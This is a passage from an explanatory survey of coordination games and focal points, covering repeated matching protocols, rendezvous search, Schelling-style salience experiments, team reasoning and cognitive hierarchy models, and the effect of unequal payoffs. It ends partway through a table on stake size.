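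As in the single-round game, agreeing on such a protocol in advance doesn't help. Goranko and colleagues show that a difference between the players does. If everyone knows a ranking of the players, the junior player can simply go where the senior one went, so two players are sure to match by the second round. In larger groups, the time depends heavily on what players can see. For four ranked players and five meeting places, their protocols guarantee that everyone meets within

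- 4 rounds if everyone sees where everyone else went;
- 13 rounds if players see only those at the same place;
- 125 rounds if players see nobody until all four have met.

A difference in patience can replace the ranking. Suppose two players see each other's choices, and each repeats its own choice for a limited number of rounds before switching to the other's. If one will wait two rounds and the other five, the first switches and they match, even though neither knew how patient the other was. If they are equally patient, they may keep switching at the same time and never match. This is probably close to how most people get past each other on a pavement, since two people rarely move at the same time.

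### A fast average or a certain finish

Guaranteeing a match is not always the fastest approach. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, study a protocol they call wait-or-move. Each player picks at random in the first round. After a miss, each tosses a coin in every round between their own first choice and the other's. The players ignore all other options, so they are back in the two-option game, which takes two more rounds on average. With m options the average is

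1/m × 1 + (1 − 1/m) × 3 = 3 − 2/m.

The players therefore need fewer than three rounds on average, however many options there are. If they always try something new, they take longer as the number of options grows, because they have to work through the unused ones. The table gives the best results two players can achieve in the matching game.

| Options | Shortest average number of rounds | Protocol with that average | Rounds that guarantee a match |
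|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | wait-or-move | none |
| 3 | 1.67 | unused options | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | wait-or-move, among others | none |
| 5 | 2.33 | unused options | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | wait-or-move | none |
| 7 | 2.71 | wait-or-move | 4 |

With seven options, players who want a guarantee have to keep trying unused ones, which takes 3 rounds on average instead of 2.71. With nine, the averages are 3.67 and 2.78.

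Kuusisto and Rönnholm also prove that, among all win-lose games in which the player with more options has m of them, the matching game takes the most rounds on average under the best protocol. The only exception is m = 3, where another game takes longer, at about 1.93 rounds. Wait-or-move keeps the average below three rounds in every two-player win-lose game, so players can use it without first analysing the game's symmetries.

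Crawford and Haller found that players may choose an option that cannot succeed in the current round, in the hope of creating a useful precedent. Suppose there are ten restaurants, and each player can also stay at home, where they can never meet. If A stays at home while B goes out, B's restaurant becomes the only one either has visited, and both can go there the next evening. If both always go out, they take 2.8 rounds on average to meet. If each stays at home with probability 1/3 until at least one has gone out, and they use wait-or-move after going to different restaurants, the average falls to about 2.5.

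### Searching without seeing the other player

Two people looking for each other in a shopping centre usually don't learn where the other has been. Mathematicians call this problem rendezvous search. In a version Steve Alpern posed in 1976, two players are in separate rooms, each with n telephones. Each phone is wired to a different phone in the other room, but neither player knows which. In each round, each player picks up a phone and says hello, and they want to reach each other as soon as possible.

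The problem is easy if the players can take different roles. One keeps the same phone while the other tries them all in random order, which takes (n + 1)/2 rounds on average. Researchers call this strategy "wait for mommy". Without assigned roles, both might wait or both might search, so they have to randomise.

In 1990, Edward Anderson and Richard Weber proposed a strategy for two players trying to meet at one of n locations. Each player treats the first location they visit as home. If they don't meet there, they proceed in blocks of n − 1 steps. In each block, each player randomly chooses either to stay at home or to tour the other n − 1 locations in random order. If one stays and the other tours, they will meet by the end of the block.

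With three locations, each player should stay with probability 1/3 and tour with probability 2/3. Suppose the players have just missed each other. A block lasts two steps, and there are three cases:

1. With probability 4/9, one stays and the other tours. They meet.
2. With probability 4/9, both tour. They can meet only at the third location, which is home to neither, and only if both visit it at the same step. This happens half the time.
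3. With probability 1/9, both stay and don't meet.

They therefore meet in a given block with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, after 1.5 steps on average. Otherwise they have used two steps and start again. If E is the average number of steps,

E = 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × (2 + E), which gives E = 2.5.

Players who chose a location at random at every step would need 3.

It took more than fifteen years to prove that no strategy has an average meeting time below 2.5. Richard Weber gave the proof in *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3* (2009), which appeared in a journal in 2012. One can list every sequence of moves up to some number of steps and record in a table how long each pair of sequences takes to meet. A strategy assigns probabilities to the sequences, and the task is to minimize the average time when both players use the same probabilities. This is hard because many strategies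 can't be improved by small changes, even though a very different strategy would do better. Weber reduced some of the times in the table to get an easier problem without these false optima. The shortest average time on the reduced table is a lower bound for the real table, and the Anderson–Weber strategy achieves that bound on the real table.

However, the strategy isn't the best for every deadline. With it, the players are still apart after four steps with probability 1/9, and Weber notes that another strategy reduces this to 1/10.

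The Anderson–Weber strategy is not optimal with four or more locations either. Weber found a better strategy for four in *The Anderson–Weber strategy is not optimal for symmetric rendezvous search on K4* (2009). In *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* (2026), Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm improved on the Anderson–Weber strategy for every number from four upwards by making some tours depend on earlier ones. When a player tours three times in a row, the third tour begins at the same location as the first two if they began at the same place, and otherwise at a location different from both. With four locations this saves only about a thousandth of a step. When they published in April 2026, the best strategy for four or more locations was still unknown.

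Not seeing the other player has a much larger effect. Counting the first visit as a round, players using the Anderson–Weber strategy take an average of 2.67 rounds to meet with three locations and 4.38 with five, compared with 1.67 and 2.33 for players who see each other's choices. When the number of locations, n, is large, the strategy takes about 0.83n rounds, while players who see each other's choices never need more than three on average.

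### Do people find these strategies?

In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey tested the two-option game in a laboratory. Each player had two platforms, and each platform worked with exactly one of the partner's, but neither player knew which. In every period, both players decided whether to switch platforms or stay, then saw what the other had chosen and whether they had succeeded. In some versions players paid to switch, so each had a reason to let the other switch instead.

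In the versions where compatible platforms always succeeded, people switched less often when switching cost more, as the theory predicts. But at first they switched less than predicted, even when it was free. The rates came closer to the prediction in later periods, once players had learned that their platforms didn't fit. This reluctance doesn't do much damage, because if both players switch 30% of the time after a miss instead of 50%, they still match in the next round with probability 42%.

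People may have trouble working out which option the history of play has singled out. According to *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, participants learned optimally when the experimenters limited both the difficulty of the task and the information available. Irrelevant information and complexity could both hinder learning, and participants did not always use the optimal strategy even when only one existed.

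A single-round experiment suggests why. Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, asked people to pick the same sector of a disk that had two black sectors and three white ones. They rotated and flipped the disk at random for each player, so "the top sector" meant nothing to a partner. In one version, the black sectors were separated by one white sector on one side and two on the other. Picking the lone white sector was the sure way to match, but some people failed to do so consistently even when playing against themselves. Others behaved differently with a partner than alone, apparently because they doubted that the partner had noticed that sector. An unused option can stand out in the same way, but this helps only if both players notice it and expect each other to.

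### Does the best strategy need its own agreement?

Goyal and Janssen object that Crawford and Haller only postpone the coordination problem. Suppose A and B have matched at Luigi's and will keep playing. They could both return every evening, or both alternate between Luigi's and Fabio's, and either plan would keep them together. But if A returns and B alternates, they miss each other the next evening, and one match at Luigi's is consistent with both plans. A has a reason to repeat the precedent only if B will too, so they still face the original problem.

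The objection does not hold with three restaurants. After a match, the other two restaurants are either both unused or differ only in which player tried them first. The players have no reliable way to move to one of them together, so the only safe plan is to return to the restaurant where they matched. Goyal and Janssen accept that the best strategy is unique here, and that a player who asks what would be best for both can work it out alone.

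Kuusisto and Rönnholm reply that if the game ends at the first match, the best protocol is unique except with four options, where infinitely many protocols are equally fast on average. They agree that players need a convention to choose among equally good protocols, but argue that rational players should adopt the optimal protocol when there is only one. This still assumes that the players want the same thing. With seven options, a player who wants the shortest average time uses wait-or-move, while one who wants a guarantee tries unused options, and the rules of the game do not determine which aim to have.

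Learning from experience doesn't avoid the problem either. Goyal and Janssen describe a player who starts with beliefs about the partner's whole plan and revises them correctly after every round. Suppose B always goes to Fabio's, but A always thinks B will more likely than not switch to Luigi's next time. A keeps going to Luigi's, and never has to give up this belief because B could always be about to switch. A would learn to go to Fabio's if A had started with even a small probability that B always goes there. Goyal and Janssen argue that players who all start with suitable beliefs of this kind already share a convention about which plans are normal.

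The agreement players need can at least be very general. Cembrano and colleagues mention a proposal to print a good rendezvous strategy in a survival guide, for people who might one day have to find each other in an unfamiliar place. The guide would not need to name any location. Once they have matched, many people already seem to follow the rule "stay with what worked". When Ballard and Boosey's players knew that their platforms were compatible, they mostly stayed on them, even in versions where a compatible pair could still fail by chance. Their choices varied more when switching was free, since switching together would then have served them just as well.

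## How do people coordinate on focal points, and why does it work?

Strangers who get only one attempt cannot learn from earlier rounds, but they can use the labels of the options, as Schelling's respondents did when they chose Grand Central as a meeting place in New York. That question was one of nine coordination puzzles that Schelling tried on what he called "an unscientific sample of respondents". In another, two people had to say "heads" or "tails" and match, and most said heads. In a third, they had to write the same positive whole number. Janssen (1998) recounts in *Focal Points* that two fifths wrote 1, while people who had to name a number without matching anyone gave all sorts of answers.

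Schelling thought people may choose the number 1 because they are looking for a rule with only one possible answer. People have many favourite numbers, such as 3 and 7, and no single favourite that everyone would recognise, but the positive whole numbers have only one smallest member. Heads has no such logical advantage over tails and is simply more conspicuous. Schelling thought finding most focal points takes some imagination, to spot a clue in the details of the situation, and some logic, to work out which option it points to.

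### Picking freely and trying to match

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) used questions like Schelling's in a controlled experiment. Some participants could answer however they liked. Others were told to try to give the same answer as a random partner in the room, whose identity they would never learn. The table shows four of the questions, with percentages from *Common salience* (Geurts, 2015).

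| Name any … | Free pickers' answers | Matchers' answers | Chance that two free pickers agree | Chance that two matchers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | rose 35%, daffodil 14%, daisy 10% | rose 67%, daisy 13%, daffodil 7% | 16% | 47% |
| year | 1971 8%, 1990 7%, 2000 7% | 1990 61%, 2000 11%, 1969 6% | 2% | 39% |
| colour | blue 39%, red 33%, green 13% | red 59%, blue 28% | 27% | 42% |
| positive number | 7 11%, 2 10%, 10 6%, 1 4.5% | 1 40%, 7 14%, 10 13%, 2 11% | 3% | 21% |

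The last two columns estimate the coordination index, which is the chance that two participants drawn at random from the same group gave the same answer. If m₁ people give the first answer, m₂ the second and so on, and there are n people in all, the index is

c = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

If six people out of ten name the rose, three the daisy and one the tulip, the index is (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.4. In a large group, the index is close to the sum of the squared shares. The figures in the table are sums of this kind, but they leave out the rarest answers, so the true values are slightly higher.

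When the experimenter supplies a fixed list of options, multiplying the index by the number of options gives the normalised index, c*, which compares the result with chance. A value of 1 means people match no more often than they would by picking at random. If the ten people had only those three flowers to choose from, c* would be 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so they would match 20% more often than chance. The highest possible value with three options is 3.

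The matchers agreed much more often than the free pickers in all four cases. They did best on questions with an obvious leader, such as car manufacturers and mountains, for which Janssen gives indexes of 0.80 and 0.79.

The matchers seem to have managed this in different ways on different questions. The free pickers already favoured the rose, and the matchers favoured it more strongly. With colours, the free pickers slightly preferred blue, but the matchers favoured red. Few free pickers chose the number 1, but it was by far the most common choice among the matchers.

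### Guessing what the other would pick

One explanation is a cognitive hierarchy. For the flower question it goes like this:

1. A level-0 player ignores the partner and names whatever flower comes to mind. An option that appeals to many such players has primary salience. Here it is the rose.
2. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner, and so names the flower that this partner is most likely to think of. The rose therefore has secondary salience too.
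3. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner and names the rose as well, and so does everyone at higher levels.

In this way, a slight preference for one option among people who pick freely can become near-unanimity among people who want to match. The theory doesn't need any real level-0 players. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, note that modellers often assume there are none, so that level-0 players exist only in other players' expectations.

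The number question is harder to explain this way. Someone who wanted to match a naive partner and knew what such partners write would write 7. The explanation can account for the popularity of 1 only if the matchers were wrong about what people write when they pick freely.

### Looking for a rule with only one answer

Mehta and colleagues also considered a third kind of salience, which they named after Schelling. Here the players compare rules for choosing, and adopt the rule that would be most likely to produce a match if both of them followed it. This is what one would expect of team reasoners, who ask "What should we do?" With numbers, the reasoning might run as follows:

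1. We could each write our favourite number, or a lucky number, or the smallest number.
2. If we both write our favourites, we will probably write different numbers.
3. If we both write the smallest, we are certain to match.
4. So I should write the smallest, which is 1.

People can coordinate on the number 1 without liking it or expecting anyone else to like it. Other evidence suggests that an option can be focal without being attractive. Faillo and colleagues cite experiments by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller in which the one label with unpleasant associations often worked as a focal point. People who didn't need to coordinate would presumably choose a smiling face over a sad one, but a single sad face among smiling ones is easy to agree on.

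A supporter of cognitive hierarchies could reply that level-0 players are drawn to whatever is odd. If so, these players should behave the same way in other games. Faillo and colleagues report that models with this assumption did poorly when Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden tested them on other types of game in 2014.

Explaining coordination by rules has its own weakness, because one can nearly always find a rule that fits the answer people gave. Mehta and colleagues therefore proposed three rules in advance for ten further games. The rules gave a prediction in eight of the games, and the predicted outcome was the most common in seven of these. But Janssen points out that players matched almost as often in the other two games. They evidently had rules that the experimenters hadn't thought of.

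*Testing team reasoning*, a more recent study of pure coordination games, reports that how strongly players identify with their group is related to how well they coordinate. Team reasoning would predict this, but a correlation alone doesn't show that identification caused the success.

### What players notice determines which rules they have

Players can't follow a rule about a feature they haven't noticed. Bacharach built variable frame theory on this point in 1993. A player's frame is the set of features the player uses to describe the options. Janssen explains the theory with ten wooden blocks, two yellow and eight red. One red block has a wavy grain, which only a careful observer will see, and the other nine have a straight grain. Two players win a prize if they choose the same block.

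The two yellow blocks look alike, so a player can decide to take "a yellow block" but has no way to decide which one. A player who has noticed both colour and grain has five rules to choose from.

| Rule | Blocks that fit it | Chance of a match if both players follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Take any block | 10 | 1/10 |
| Take a straight-grained block | 9 | 1/9 |
| Take a red block | 8 | 1/8 |
| Take a yellow block | 2 | 1/2 |
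| Take the wavy block | 1 | 1 |

If both players were sure to notice the grain, they should take the wavy block. Suppose instead that everyone notices colour, but each player notices the grain only with probability v, which Bacharach calls its availability. A player who misses the grain takes a yellow block. If players who notice the grain take the wavy block, they match only when their partner has noticed it too, which has probability v. If they ignore the grain and take a yellow block, they match half the time, whatever their partner has noticed. Taking the wavy block is therefore the better rule for players who notice the grain when v is above 1/2.

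A pair who could plan before looking at the blocks would set a higher threshold. Going for the wavy block also spoils the chances of a partner who hasn't noticed it. If the players notice things independently, the plan succeeds with probability

v² + (1 − v)²/2,

which is above 1/2 only when v > 2/3.

In both versions the players have to weigh how rare a feature is against how likely the partner is to notice it. Janssen later extended the theory to options with any number of features and showed that in nearly all cases players do better by following it than by ignoring the labels.

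The theory also explains why people sometimes fail to match. One player may see the wavy grain, think that anyone would, and choose that block while the other takes a yellow one. Or both may see it but differ over how noticeable it is. But Janssen warns that a theorist who can set v freely after seeing the choices can explain almost anything. The theory makes real predictions only when researchers measure v separately, as Bernasconi and Bacharach tried to do in 1997 using earlier experiments.

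### Mannheim and Paris

The three explanations often predict the same choice. Most people asked to name a flower think of the rose, and "name the best-known flower" is also a sensible rule for a team. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter needs options where the odd one out is not the one people would pick for its own sake.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used lists like Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, where only Mannheim isn't a capital. They asked participants to pick freely, to guess what somebody else had picked, and to match a partner. In cognitive hierarchy theory, matchers choose what they think others would pick, so their answers should resemble the guesses. Team reasoners should choose Mannheim, because "the one that isn't a capital" describes a single option and "a capital" describes four. Variable frame theory also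 predicts Mannheim, if enough players think to sort the towns by whether they are capitals.

In the Dutch experiment, 17% guessed that another person had picked Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they were trying to match. This gap is hard to reconcile with a cognitive hierarchy. In the English experiment, one list was Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais was the odd one out, but 51% guessed that another person had picked Paris, and 61% chose Paris when they were trying to match. The English participants seem to have worked out what others would pick and chosen the same city.

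A second kind of game replaced the place names with payoffs. In a typical example, the players could match on any of four options for 10 each, or on a fifth option for 9 each, and the labels didn't make any option stand out. If both players try for a 10, they match only one time in four and get 2.5 each on average, whereas if both choose the 9, they get 9 each. A player who expects the partner to choose at random goes for a 10, because its average payoff is 10/5 = 2, compared with 9/5 = 1.8 for the 9. Faillo and colleagues report that large majorities chose the 9 in the Dutch experiment, as team reasoning predicts. In the English experiment, players chose all five options about equally often, which fits neither prediction.

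Bardsley and colleagues thought both groups seemed able to recognise which way of thinking the situation called for, because most people within each experiment found focal points in the same way. But the two experiments used different lists, so the contrast may come from the lists as much as from the people. It may also come from the order of the tasks. Between the games with payoffs, the Dutch participants played matching games with many odd ones out, and Bardsley and colleagues suggest that this prepared them to see the 9, the odd one out, as useful.

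Faillo and colleagues tested a related idea, that people tend to overlook the unique option when each of the others, taken separately, would pay both players more. Their results supported it. They doubt that any single theory will explain coordination, and they think different games prompt people to reason in different ways. The evidence still favours team reasoning in some of these games. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) compared the theories again in a version of Hi-Lo where mismatches also have payoffs. These payoffs were chosen so that players who reason in levels would miss the best outcome. According to Faillo and colleagues, team reasoning did better.

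With the place names, choosing Mannheim was the cleverer rule but was less successful than choosing Paris. Two English players would both choose Paris 37% of the time. Two Dutch players would both choose Mannheim 19% of the time, because more than half the Dutch participants chose one of the capitals.

### Famous options get in the way

The Dutch figure looks less impressive compared with how well people could have coordinated using the same clue. Gneezy and Rottenstreich measured this in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024) by varying how famous the options were. Students in San Diego chose among two American presidents and a Chinese city, and earned $5 if their choices matched. Each student shuffled the cards showing the names, so nobody could use their order as a clue.

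Other students picked freely from the same options and then guessed what someone else had picked. Another group had to spot the odd one out. They earned $5 if they and a partner both chose the option that an earlier participant had called different from the rest. The table shows the percentage who chose the city.

| Options | Picked it freely | Guessed it | Chose it to match | Named it as different | Chance that two matchers agree |
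|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin, James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| Shanghai, Abraham Lincoln, George Washington | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% | 33% |
| Shanghai, James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce | 71% | 76% | 74% | 94% | 58% |
| Tianjin, Abraham Lincoln, George Washington | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% | 34% |

When the names of a city and two presidents were all obscure, 64% of players trying to match chose the city, Tianjin. Two players agreed 47% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, giving a normalised index of 1.41. When all three names were famous, the index was 0.98, so players did no better than if they had picked at random, although 92% of the students in the other task could name the odd one out. When the city was obscure and the presidents were famous, most players chose a president and split almost evenly between the two.

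In a follow-up, nearly all of the students classed Shanghai, Lincoln and Washington as prominent, and nearly all expected others to say the same. But they couldn't use prominence to single out one option, because it applied to two or three at once.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that people reason as a team about differences when nothing on the list is famous, and instead guess what appeals to others when something is. The first half of this seems well supported, since more people chose Tianjin when trying to match than guessed that others had picked it. The second half fits the results less well. When all three names were famous, half of the people guessing others' picks expected Shanghai, which was in fact the most popular free pick. A level-1 player who knew this should have chosen Shanghai every time, as would a team reasoner. Yet only 38% of the people trying to match chose it, so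 famous names seem to have disrupted both kinds of reasoning.

A second experiment used photographs of three women and one man. The man was the odd one out in every set.

- When all four were unknown, 57% chose the man.
- When all four were film stars, 35% chose the man, Zach Galifianakis.
- When only the man was famous, 90% chose him.
- When only the women were famous, 25% chose the man.

The last result also counts against variable frame theory. Bacharach assumed that players often think of "choose a famous one" as an option but not "choose an obscure one". This still leaves "choose the man", which describes only one person, so the theory predicts that players will choose him.

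The choice among four film stars shows how a good rule can make players less likely to match when only some of them follow it. Only 6% of people guessing another person's pick named Galifianakis, but 35% of those trying to match chose him, probably because they were looking for the odd one out. Many other matchers chose one of the actresses, so two matchers agreed just 26% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If they had chosen in the same proportions as the guessers, half of whom named Jennifer Lawrence, they would have agreed 36% of the time.

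Fame and popularity usually go together, and the students also tended to like Lincoln and Washington. To separate fame from popularity, Gneezy and Rottenstreich ran a small pilot with three airlines that their students neither liked nor disliked. When students looked for the odd one out, 82% named jetBlue. When they tried to match, only 20% chose it, and the rest split evenly between American and United.

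### What two strangers need to have in common

A focal point helps only if both players notice the same feature and use the same rule. Suppose half of a population picks the odd one out, the other half picks the most famous option, and these options differ. Either rule would guarantee a match if everyone used it, but with the population split, two strangers match half the time.

A player can therefore reason well and still choose badly. In the game with Tianjin, Lincoln and Washington, choosing Tianjin is the only plan based on these categories that would guarantee a match if both players adopted it. But against the students who played, Tianjin matched 22% of the time and Washington 40%. Someone paired with a stranger from this group would have done better to pick a president and risk picking the wrong one.

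The range of options also affects which rule people use. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) asked people to match on a car manufacturer. According to Gneezy and Rottenstreich, the most common answer was Ferrari when people chose between Ferrari, Ford, Mercedes, BMW and Honda, and Ford when they could name any manufacturer. Ferrari's racing history makes it stand out from the other four, but an open list includes other manufacturers with such a history. Two players with different lists in mind could therefore both reason sensibly and name different manufacturers.

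Players also need some shared knowledge of the world. For example, they have to know which towns are capitals to see that Mannheim is not one. The year 1990 was presumably the current year when Mehta and colleagues tested people, so those asked the same question today would be unlikely to choose it.

### Does standing out give a reason to choose?

Even if an option stands out to both players and both know it, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert doubts that this gives either of them a reason to choose it. Geurts sets out Gilbert's argument from 1989 in steps:

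1. Suppose that an option stands out to A and to B, and that this is common knowledge between them.
2. The fact that an option stands out is not in itself a reason to choose it.
3. A has a reason to choose it only if A has a reason to expect that B will.
4. B is in the same position, so they face the same regress as in the restaurant game, and neither ever reaches a reason to choose.

Lewis had offered a solution in 1969, which was that people tend to pick what stands out when they have nothing better to go on, or at least expect each other to. If A has grounds to believe this about B, then A has an ordinary reason to choose the option that stands out. Gilbert's argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about players who know only that the option stands out. But this reason depends on a fact about human psychology, so A needs evidence for it, and the evidence is good for roses but poor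 for three famous names.

Geurts similarly argues that people's reasoning is limited and that it is perfectly rational for them to take each other's limits into account. On this view, requiring players to derive everything from rationality alone is too strict.

Sugden's answer is team reasoning. A asks which rule would be best for both of them to follow, finds that "choose the odd one out" would make a match certain, and follows it. But the players may not describe the game in the same way. In Sugden's 1995 model, as summarised by Janssen, a random process assigns each player a private description of the game. Whether the best rule for the pair guarantees a match then depends on how closely the two descriptions agree. If they are unrelated, for example, the rule "choose the first on the list" does not help the players match.

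Schelling was less concerned with where the reason to choose a focal point comes from. He argued that a theory of how people ought to play must do at least as well as people do without it. Under a theory where players disregard the labels on ten options, they have a 10% chance of matching, and ordinary people often do much better. This is a strong objection to ignoring labels altogether, but it doesn't settle which label a player should use.

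### Is a focal point a convention under another name?

Going to Grand Central was not a convention in Lewis's sense, because finding a stranger in New York without instructions is not a recurring situation. Lewis treated salience as one of the things that can start a convention. If people coordinate once because an option stood out, that sets a precedent, which makes the option stand out more the next time.

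But matching games in general do recur, and "choose what stands out" could be a convention for all of them. For it to be a convention, some other rule would have to work just as well. Gilbert supplied one in an objection to Gauthier's treatment of the two London stations, and Janssen finds the objection convincing. Anyone who can think of seeking what stands out can also think of seeking what doesn't, which works just as well when there are only two stations, so Gauthier's principle can't select between the two plans.

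With more than two options, the reversed rule stops working. If one restaurant out of ten stands out, "go to one that doesn't" leaves nine to choose from. The original rule, "go to the one that stands out", is then better for any pair of players, whatever their customs. This makes it less arbitrary than a rule like driving on the right, and it is why team reasoning can recommend it.

The choice becomes arbitrary again when several rules each give a single answer. For the English players, "the most famous city" gave Paris and "the one that isn't a capital" gave Calais. The payoffs don't favour either rule, so choosing between them is another matching game with two options. If people succeed at it, it is probably because they share a habit of considering fame before categories. Such a habit serves the same purpose as a convention, even if nobody has thought of it as one.

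Something like a convention formed in a third experiment by Gneezy and Rottenstreich. Students played seven rounds with a new partner each time, and after every round they saw how everyone in their session had chosen. In the sessions that kept the same three options throughout (Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver), the median rate of matching rose from 37% to 85%. Players moved to whichever name had been most popular in their session at the start, not to Driver as the only man. The share who chose him fell from 22% to 13%.

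In other sessions the options changed every round, but one was always the odd one out, such as the Pacific Ocean beside Honda and Toyota. Players could improve only by learning the general rule, and the matching rate fell from 42% to 34%. The share choosing the odd one out rose to about 50% in the fifth and sixth rounds, but dropped back to 30% in the last round, when the film stars appeared.

People may learn more from a single partner than from a crowd. Gneezy and Rottenstreich contrast their result with a 2012 experiment by Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui, who kept the same pairs together and showed them a new set of four pictures each round. Each player learned which picture the partner had chosen. At first people mostly chose pictures they liked. Later many pairs matched more often than chance by choosing pictures that resembled earlier ones, including some that neither partner liked. The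 pictures they matched on differed markedly between pairs, so someone who had learned to match with one partner could not count on matching with another.

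## What happens to focal points when the players' interests differ?

In the experiments on roses, presidents and capital cities, matching paid both players the same whichever option they chose, so neither had a reason to resist the option that stood out. Schelling was interested in these games mainly for what they might show about bargaining, where people want an agreement but not the same one. According to the survey *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, he expected incidental details to matter even when the bargainers can talk. With a fixed deadline, there comes a point when neither can reply to the other, and they have to make compatible choices without communicating. If both know which agreement will stand out at that point, they can also expect it earlier in the bargaining.

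This argument assumes that a focal point still helps players coordinate when it favours one of them. For example, one restaurant in Battle of the Sexes might be much better known than the other.

### The Sears Tower and ten cents

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people to imagine playing a game with a University of Chicago student. Each player chose between the world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When a match on either building would pay each player $100, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, two players paired at random would have an 82% chance of matching.

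In another version, a match at the Sears Tower would pay one player $101 and the other $100, and a match at the AT&T Building would pay the reverse. The player who earns less at the Sears Tower would give up only $1 by matching there instead of at the AT&T Building, but would risk missing out on $100 by not going there. Yet only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower, and the chance of a match fell to about 52%, barely above the 50% expected from tossing coins.

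No one was paid in the skyscraper game, so Crawford and colleagues ran a similar one for money. Players chose between the letters X and Y, of which X stands out somewhat more. The table shows the choices by role, taken from the lecture slides *Master Class on Structural Nonequilibrium Models*, and the match rates they imply.

| Options | Payoffs from a match | Unfavoured players who chose the salient option | Favoured players who chose it | Chance of a match |
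|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sears Tower, AT&T (imaginary) | $100 each | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Sears Tower, AT&T (imaginary) | $100 and $101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Sears Tower, AT&T (imaginary) | $100 and $110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X, Y (paid) | $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X, Y (paid) | $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X, Y (paid) | $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| X, Y (paid) | $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

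Paying one player ten cents more reduced the chance of a match from 64% to 38%. Average earnings fell from about $3.20 to $1.90, although each player would have earned at least $5 if both had followed the label. A maximin player can guarantee an average of about $2.50 in this game.

How people failed to coordinate also varied with the size of the difference. When it was ten cents, most players in both roles chose the option their partner preferred, but when it was $1 or $5, most chose the option they preferred themselves. In both cases, partners tended to choose different letters.

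Team reasoning does not predict this. A pair that asks "What should we do?" should notice that only the label distinguishes the options, and that ten cents matters little compared with failing to coordinate. What team reasoning implies is less clear when the difference is large. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) uses a definition under which each player follows the rule that would be best for each of them if all followed it. Such a rule rarely exists when one outcome pays a player $10 and the other $5. Bacharach's version avoids this problem by giving the pair a single aim, but it then predicts X in all four games.

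### An explanation by levels of reasoning

Crawford and colleagues explained the reversal with a cognitive hierarchy in which players at the lowest level, level 0, react to money as well as to labels. They lean towards X when the payoffs are equal, and towards whichever option pays them more when the payoffs are unequal. Suppose they choose that higher-paying option 52% of the time.

1. An unfavoured level-1 player, who earns more from Y, expects the partner to choose X with probability 0.52. If a match on Y pays this player $5.10, X is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 and Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45. The player gives way and chooses X.
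2. A favoured level-1 player reasons in the same way about a partner who leans towards Y, and so gives way by choosing Y.
3. Level-2 players expect their partner to give way, so they insist on their own favourite.
4. If 70% of players are at level 1 and 30% at level 2, then 70% of the unfavoured players and 30% of the favoured players choose X. The actual figures were 78% and 28%.
5. Now raise the higher payoff to $6. For the unfavoured level-1 player, Y is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88, which is more than $2.60. Level-1 players now insist, and level-2 players give way. The predicted shares for X become 30% and 70%, and the actual ones were 33% and 61%.

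The same reasoning applies when the higher payoff is $10. In both patterns, two randomly chosen players match 42% of the time.

This account explains an odd result neatly, but the reversal appears only if level-0 players choose their own favourite between 50.5% and 54.5% of the time, and nobody measured that figure separately. The model also implies that everyone will choose X when the payoffs are equal, although a quarter of the players did not. It fits the skyscraper game poorly too, because with 70% of players at level 1, players in the two roles should have chosen the Sears Tower at very different rates, but the rates were about equal.

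Games in which the players' interests are directly opposed provide some support for the general approach. In an experiment by Ariel Rubinstein and Amos Tversky, one player hid a prize in one of four boxes marked A, B, A, A, and the other could open one box. In equilibrium the hider uses each box a quarter of the time, and the labels make no difference. In the experiment, 37% of hiders used the third box, perhaps because it was the least conspicuous, and 46% of seekers looked there. Seekers found the prize 32% of the time, but hiders could have kept this down to 25% by choosing a box at random.

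Crawford and Iriberri explained these choices in 2007 with level-0 players who are drawn to the conspicuous boxes. Level-1 hiders avoid those boxes and use the third one, and level-2 seekers expect this and open it. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* recounts that the same mixture of levels, without refitting, also accounted well for players' early choices in a card game. This is better evidence for the model than a fit to one game would be. But the mixture had 19% of players at level 1 and about half at level 3 or 4, whereas the account of the X and Y games has 70% at level 1 and none above level 2. Someone predicting a stranger's choice would need to know which mixture applies.

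### Does more money help?

People might ignore a label because they don't think hard about a small prize. To test this, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the amount at stake in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*. They gave each of 288 students at the University of East Anglia two slips of paper, marked A and B. Each student played once, putting one slip in an envelope and earning money if an anonymous partner chose the same letter. Parravano and Poulsen expected A to stand out because it is the first letter of the alphabet and the usual name for a first plan.

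| Payoffs from a match | Unfavoured players who chose A | Favoured players who chose A | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 each | 85% | 85% | 75% |
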